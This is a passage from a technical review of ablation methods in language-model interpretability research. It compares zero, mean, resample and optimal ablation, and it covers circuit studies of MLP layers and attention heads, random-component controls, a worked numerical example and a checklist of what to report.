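The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a by-product of resampling, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In the three largest models, adding the extra connections raised accuracy by at most 0.004 under zero ablation, even on the connections' own band, so there was hardly any gain to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was two to four times as large as under resampling, but noisier.

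Their main conclusion, that the circuits carry out the same computation, doesn't depend on this point. Under resampling, the extra connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own.

#### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

The same study compares two ways of deciding what belongs to a circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the connections the algorithm selected, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Many circuit studies use something like the source-level test.

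Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections shared by all the word sets at both source level and edge level. Accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level but only between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level. The gap grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest.

A source-level test particularly favors early MLP layers. Pythia-1.4B has 24 blocks, each with 16 heads and an MLP layer. In the researchers' graph, the first block's MLP layer can send its output to 17 components in each of the 23 later blocks and to the final output, for a total of 392 connections. If the algorithm selects one of them, a source-level test keeps all 392. The layer then works normally for the whole network, much as the MLP layers do in the IOI evaluation.

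The study provides less evidence about MLP layers than about attention. Between 75% and 93% of the connections that appeared for only one band were attention connections, and the paper doesn't ablate MLP layers separately. The algorithm's output is also unstable. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all three repetitions on the same band. So if a single run leaves out a connection from an MLP layer, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

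### Which ablation gives the smallest circuit

Several results suggest that a circuit needs more components under zero ablation than under other methods to reach the same performance. García-Carrasco and colleagues could delete far less of GPT-2 small with zero ablation than with mean ablation before its accuracy collapsed. In the compiled model of Miller and colleagues, the circuit needs an extra connection under zero ablation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their circuits with zero ablation, performance fell to near chance in the models with 410 million parameters or more. This last result is partly due to the search, which used resample ablation and kept only the connections that matter under it. A search with zero ablation would have kept others.

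The smallest circuit that reaches a given loss should be no larger under optimal ablation than under zero, mean or independent resample ablation. Li and Janson's proof that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap than optimal ablation also works for many components at once, as long as each ablated component sends the same replacement value along all its ablated connections. The other three methods satisfy this condition, so any circuit that reaches a given loss under one of them also reaches it under optimal ablation, provided the fitted constants are the best ones.

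Li and Janson applied the method to circuit discovery, where the best constants change whenever a component enters or leaves the circuit.

The constants may also perform part of the task. Each head in GPT-2 small can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, so constants restricted to those subspaces would have 144 × 64 = 9,216 free parameters across all the heads. The 12 MLP layers, with 768 each, would have another 9,216, half of the total, although they are only 12 of the 156 components.

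A faithfulness score should subtract what the fitted constants achieve on their own. On the greater-than task, for example, the constants alone can push the model towards late year endings. m(∅) therefore has to be measured on a fully ablated model with constants fitted to that model.

### MLP layers that appear in every circuit

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. This tests whether the model needs the circuit, not whether the circuit is sufficient on its own. They used six tasks, including IOI, two-digit addition and science exam questions, and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

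The researchers ranked all attention heads and MLP layers on each of 1,000 prompts per task, using a gradient-based estimate of importance called EAP-IG. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts. They measured necessity as the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of other components, divided by the intact model's accuracy. They also measured a specificity gap, the number of additional percentage points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated instead of another task's.

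They repeated everything with individual MLP neurons as the units, and with mean ablation in place of zero ablation:

| Units | Measure | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Necessity | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and MLP layers | Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| MLP neurons | Necessity | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| MLP neurons | Specificity gap | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

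Here, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation of heads and MLP layers had a correlation of 0.97 over all pairs of tasks. This doesn't contradict the IOI results, where small changes in method changed the score a lot, because accuracy is a coarser measure than the logit difference. Ablating a large share of a model's MLP layers also does so much damage that the replacement value may hardly matter.

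In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of the average circuit. For addition, all 28 MLP layers were in the top 10% of components on nearly every prompt. Of the 17 components shared by all six of the model's circuits, 14 were MLP layers. The specificity gap is tiny because ablating any task's circuit removes much the same MLP layers. Li and Subramani suggest that these layers do work that every task needs, such as converting tokens into a useful form, but they leave analyzing the layers to future work.

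The necessity scores for whole layers have a weakness that the choice of ablation can't fix. The random comparison set should have the same mix of heads and MLP layers as the circuit but share none of its components, which is impossible when the circuit contains every MLP layer. This is the case for addition in Llama-3.2-3B. The comparison set there can contain only heads, so part of the measured necessity is the difference between removing all the MLP layers and removing none.

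The share of MLP layers in these circuits also depends on how the researchers estimated importance. MLP layers made up 95% of Gemma 2 2B's circuit for IOI with EAP-IG, but 19% with RelP, the method Arora and colleagues preferred for neurons.

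## Reading results that disagree, and what to report

Two ablation studies of the same MLP layer can disagree because they used different prompts, token positions or scores, even if they used the same ablation. In Guo and colleagues' work on factual recall, the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked 9th on one list and 1st on another mostly because the lists used different scores. Once all three match, the pattern of the remaining disagreement often suggests its cause.

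### What each pattern suggests

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect under zero ablation, small under mean ablation | Later layers depend on a constant part of the output, or zeroing it rescales the residual stream | Use an average over ordinary web text; freeze the LayerNorm scales; leave the first token position intact |
| Large under resampling, small under zero ablation | The other prompt's output misleads later layers, and the layer's average output matters little | Use mean or optimal ablation; take values from prompts that share the original's last word |
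| Small for each layer alone, large for several together | The layers duplicate each other, later layers compensate, or many small contributions add up | Ablate pairs and compare the result with the sum of the single effects; hold later layers at their intact outputs |
| Large when restoring the layer after Gaussian noise, small after token replacement | Noise disables components that would oppose the restored output, or the two prompts share the information the layer carries | Try several partner prompts; patch in the opposite direction; check how later layers behave under noise |
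| Large direct effect, small total effect | Later layers cancel or replace the layer's contribution | Ablate the layer together with the ones that respond to it; freeze the LayerNorm scales |

For the first pattern, replacing the layer's output with its web-text average keeps the effect small if the layer outputs the same constant on all text, and makes it larger if the constant is specific to the task.

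The difference between ablation results for a layer can depend on the task. For the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, swapping had a larger effect than zeroing on factual recall but a smaller effect on indirect object identification (IOI).

### A worked example

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, each correct on half of the prompts, with a logit difference of 4.0. MLP layer A contributes 1.5 of this, and the other components contribute 2.5. The experimenter doesn't know three further facts about the model:

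- A later MLP layer, B, contributes nothing while A works normally. If A's contribution changes, B makes up 60% of the change.
- Later layers need a constant part of A's output. Without it, the whole logit difference halves.
- Gaussian noise in the input stops B from responding to A.

The experiments would then give these results:

| Experiment | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablate A | Drop of 2.3 | 4.0 − (2.5 + 0.9)/2 |
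| Mean-ablate A | Drop of 0.6 | 1.5 lost, 0.9 restored by B |
| Give A its output from a prompt with the opposite answer | Drop of 1.2 | 3.0 lost, 1.8 restored by B |
| Mean-ablate B | No drop | B contributes nothing while A is intact |
| Mean-ablate A and B together | Drop of 1.5 | B can't respond |
| Change only A's direct path to the output | Drop of 1.5 | A's own contribution |
| Restore A after Gaussian noise | 0.38 of the gap | 1.5/4.0 |
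| Restore A after token replacement | 0.15 of the gap | (3.0 − 1.8)/8.0 |

The gap between 2.3 and 0.6 points to a constant that later layers need. Resampling from the opposite answer causes twice the drop that mean ablation does, as the linear calculation predicts, so there is no sign that the replacement misleads the model in any further way. The joint drop of 1.5 exceeds the sum of the single drops, 0.6, so B must be compensating for A. The direct effect is also 1.5, which supports the same conclusion.

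The noise and replacement results differ by a factor of 2.5. After token replacement, B still works and opposes the restored signal, since that signal doesn't match the rest of the corrupted run. After noise, B doesn't respond, so the score of 0.38 is A's direct share of the logit difference. The experimenter couldn't infer this from the two scores alone, but could check it by recording B's output in both runs.

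These results support the following claim:

On these prompts, layer A contributes 1.5 of the 4.0 logit difference directly. Ablating A alone lowers the difference by only 0.6, because layer B compensates for the other 0.9. Later layers also depend on a constant part of A's output, and removing that as well lowers the difference by a further 1.7.

Someone who ran only mean ablation might call the layer unimportant, although it supplies more than a third of the logit difference. With only zero ablation, they might conclude that more than half of the logit difference comes from what A computes about each prompt, although a fixed vector could replace most of what zeroing removed. None of the experiments shows what information A's signal contains or how A behaves on other tasks.

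### Matching the ablation to the question

Zero ablation is the natural choice for testing whether the model needs the layer at all. It suits someone who wants to prune the model, or to list everything required to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, including the constants. For layer A, zero ablation gives 2.3.

To test whether the layer's variation within the task matters, the experimenter should use mean ablation over the task's prompts, and use optimal ablation to check whether inserting the mean itself harms performance. The result for layer A is 0.6.

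To test whether the layer carries the information that separates two prompts, the experimenter should patch between them. For layer A, patching gives 1.2. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest, for example, pairing an English prompt about the Colosseum with an Italian one to find where the model represents the language. They recommend patching rather than zero or mean ablation in most situations, because it changes one feature of the input while controlling for the rest.

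Results from all three methods are usually averages over prompts. To measure the worst case, an experimenter would have to search for the most damaging replacement value.

Choosing an ablation can be difficult even when the research question is clear. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied attention heads that become active in language models after training on mathematical reasoning. They wanted to know what happens when a group of heads is completely off, and chose zero ablation partly because mean ablation hardly distinguished the groups. In a pilot test on competition problems, mean-ablating either five "reasoning" heads or five heads from the original model's circuit lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. They argue that a suitable average is hard to construct when prompts vary in length, meaning and stage of reasoning.

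That is a good reason to distrust their average, but separating two groups doesn't make an ablation more accurate, since the groups may matter about equally. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 0 on all four reasoning benchmarks, which is also hard to interpret. Those heads may do work that every task needs, or the model may need only a constant part of their output. A mean ablation of the same heads could help distinguish these explanations. Park and colleagues interpret their zero-ablation results only as evidence of what the model needs when the heads are missing entirely.

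### Is mean ablation only a cheap form of resampling?

Miller and colleagues' claim that the ablation partly defines the task prompted an online debate about mean ablation. One reader asked whether anyone would want it except as a cheaper approximation to resample ablation. To state the argument precisely, let f(x, y) be the model's output when the circuit receives its normal values x and everything else receives the replacement values y. On the reader's view, the quantity of interest is the average output over many replacements:

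E[f(x, y)]

Mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), which takes one run once E[y] is available. A single resample computes f(x, y) for one y. Both estimate the full average of f(x, y) over y and take little compute.

One of the paper's authors replied that mean ablation doesn't take less compute than resampling as researchers usually do it, since both only overwrite activations. The author also thought mean ablation was useful in its own right, because resampling biases the model towards a particular wrong output. The reader then explained that they had been comparing mean ablation with a form of resampling that averages over all the corrupted inputs, which takes more compute.

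Averaging over all the draws would remove the bias of a single draw, but not a bias they all share. In Miller and colleagues' test with athletes, every replacement favoured a different sport, so averaging over more of them would still give 0% accuracy. To avoid this, the reference distribution would have to include athletes who play the same sport.

The result also depends on what the experimenter averages. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 under half of the replacements and 0.01 under the other half. Averaging these probabilities gives 0.5, for a logarithmic loss of 0.69. Averaging the two losses gives about 2.3, which is higher because it includes the harm from spoofing.

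The mean has no special status for estimating typical behaviour over a set of inputs. But if the aim is to remove a layer's information without supplying any in its place, replacing the layer's output with its mean often comes closer to that than using its output from one other prompt.

Researchers who build circuits from sparse autoencoder features favour mean ablation for a different reason. It limits the circuit to features that vary between examples. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe a model's activations using a small number of active features chosen from many thousands. In a task about Python code, a feature that indicates "this is Python" is active on every prompt. Mean ablation holds the feature at its average value, so the circuit can leave it out. With zero ablation, the circuit would have to include that feature and every other constant feature that the model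 needs.

This is a good argument against zero ablation for that purpose, but it isn't a reason to prefer the mean over resampling, because activations from another Python prompt would also preserve the "this is Python" feature.

### Controls

#### Ablating random components

A large drop means little if ablating any similar set of components would cause it. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this by having OLMo 1B, an open language model, continue sequences such as days of the week or consecutive numbers. The model got 80.5% of 118 sequences right before ablation. Mean-ablating five attention heads in layer 0, which Xu selected for their strong attention to the current token, reduced accuracy to zero.

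In a single random draw, ablating five other heads from the same layer lowered accuracy by 40.7 points, which made the chosen heads look twice as important. Over ten draws, the average drop was 57.5 points with a standard deviation of 18.1, so the drop from ablating the chosen heads was only 1.4 times the random average, or about 1.3 standard deviations above it. According to Xu, layer-0 heads do essential processing of the input, so losing any five of them is destructive. Accuracy also couldn't fall below zero, which may have hidden part of the difference.

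The control gave a much clearer result on the greater-than task in Pythia 1B. Ablating five selected heads in layers 4 to 11 reduced performance by 68.6 points, while ablating random heads from the same layers caused no drop in any of ten draws.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units most involved in judging whether sentences are grammatical. Mean-ablating them lowered performance by 7.88% on average, slightly more than the 5.82% drop from ablating random units.

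This control has no exact equivalent for a whole MLP layer, because each block has only one. Experimenters who ablate selected neurons can compare them with random neurons from the same layer. For a whole layer, they can add a random vector with the same norm as the change the ablation made, or ablate other MLP layers, though those are at different depths and may have different roles.

#### Repeating the test with another ablation

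A forum post from May 2026 shows how a second ablation can change the conclusion. Its author trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that activated when a word appeared for the second time. To find the attention head responsible, the author ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 synthetic sequences. Zeroing head 3 lowered the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean over the same sequences raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head changed the feature's activation by more than about 14%.

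The author drafted a write-up presenting head 3 as the source of the feature, but dropped the claim after running mean ablation. The evidence doesn't establish that the head is irrelevant, though. Every test sequence contained a repetition, so the head's average output over those sequences may itself carry a signal that a word has occurred before, which mean ablation would leave in place. Averaging over sequences without repetitions would test this. Several heads may also produce the feature together, as the author acknowledges, and the experiment covers only one layer of one model.

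This example and Xu's both concern attention heads. The reasoning applies equally to MLP layers and neurons, but the disagreements there may be larger or smaller.

A second ablation adds the most information when a component's mean is far from zero. In the study of grammatical judgements, the drops from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families whose mean activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means were often well away from zero. The paper describes its mean as taken over all units in all layers. If that mean was a single number for the whole model, positive and negative units would partly cancel, and the high correlations would show only that the replacement value was nearly zero.

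How much the ablation method matters also depends on the type of test. When *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components that its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed within seven percentage points. When the paper kept only those components and replaced the rest, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeroing the rest also deletes components that push against the prediction, which can overstate how well the kept components produce it on their own.

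*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem. In a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters, one set of attention heads preserved 69.9% of the model's accuracy when the other heads were zeroed, yet zeroing that set lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that the other heads may duplicate the set's work, or that zeroing the other heads removes interference. A circuit study should therefore test both removing the circuit and removing everything else, with more than one replacement value in each test.

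The second ablation can also be too destructive to serve as a check. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their circuit comparison using mean ablation, the connections shared by all the circuits had an accuracy of at most 0.005 in the three larger models. In those models, the comparison measures how much a few extra connections help a circuit that barely works, so failing to reproduce the original result is weak evidence against it.

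### What to report

A reader can only use the diagnostic table if the study describes the measurement fully. The table below lists the minimum, with entries for the mean ablation of layer A:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Zeros, a mean, another prompt's output or a fitted constant | Mean output, separate for each position |
| Reference distribution and size | Which inputs supplied the values, and how many | 500 task prompts, with each answer correct on half |
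| Positions | Which tokens, and whether they include the first | Final token only |
| Unit patched | Layer, neuron, connection or group | Whole output of layer A |
| Direction | Corrupted values into the clean run, or clean values into the corrupted run | Mean into the clean run |
| Metric | The score, and whether changes in opposite directions can cancel | Average drop in logit difference; changes can cancel |
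| Spread across prompts | Standard deviation, and how many prompts got worse | Drop of 0.6, standard deviation 0.4; 467 of 500 got worse |
| LayerNorm | Whether the scales stayed at their intact values | Not frozen |

Reporting more than one metric takes little extra work, because the experimenter can compute them all from the same runs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this, and Xu's results show why accuracy alone isn't enough. On the greater-than task, ablating five selected heads in OLMo 1B lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, from 99.6%, but lowered the difference between the average logits of later and earlier years by 1.98, from about 5.0. The ablation weakened the model's preference for the right answers but seldom changed which token ranked first.

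Studies should also report the intact model's score. Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one on 57% of IOI prompts, and concludes that the model can't do the task. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. The set-ups must differ somehow, perhaps in the wording of the prompts or how they split into tokens. An ablation experiment that started from 57% would have almost no correct behaviour to remove, so every MLP layer could look unimportant whatever the replacement value.
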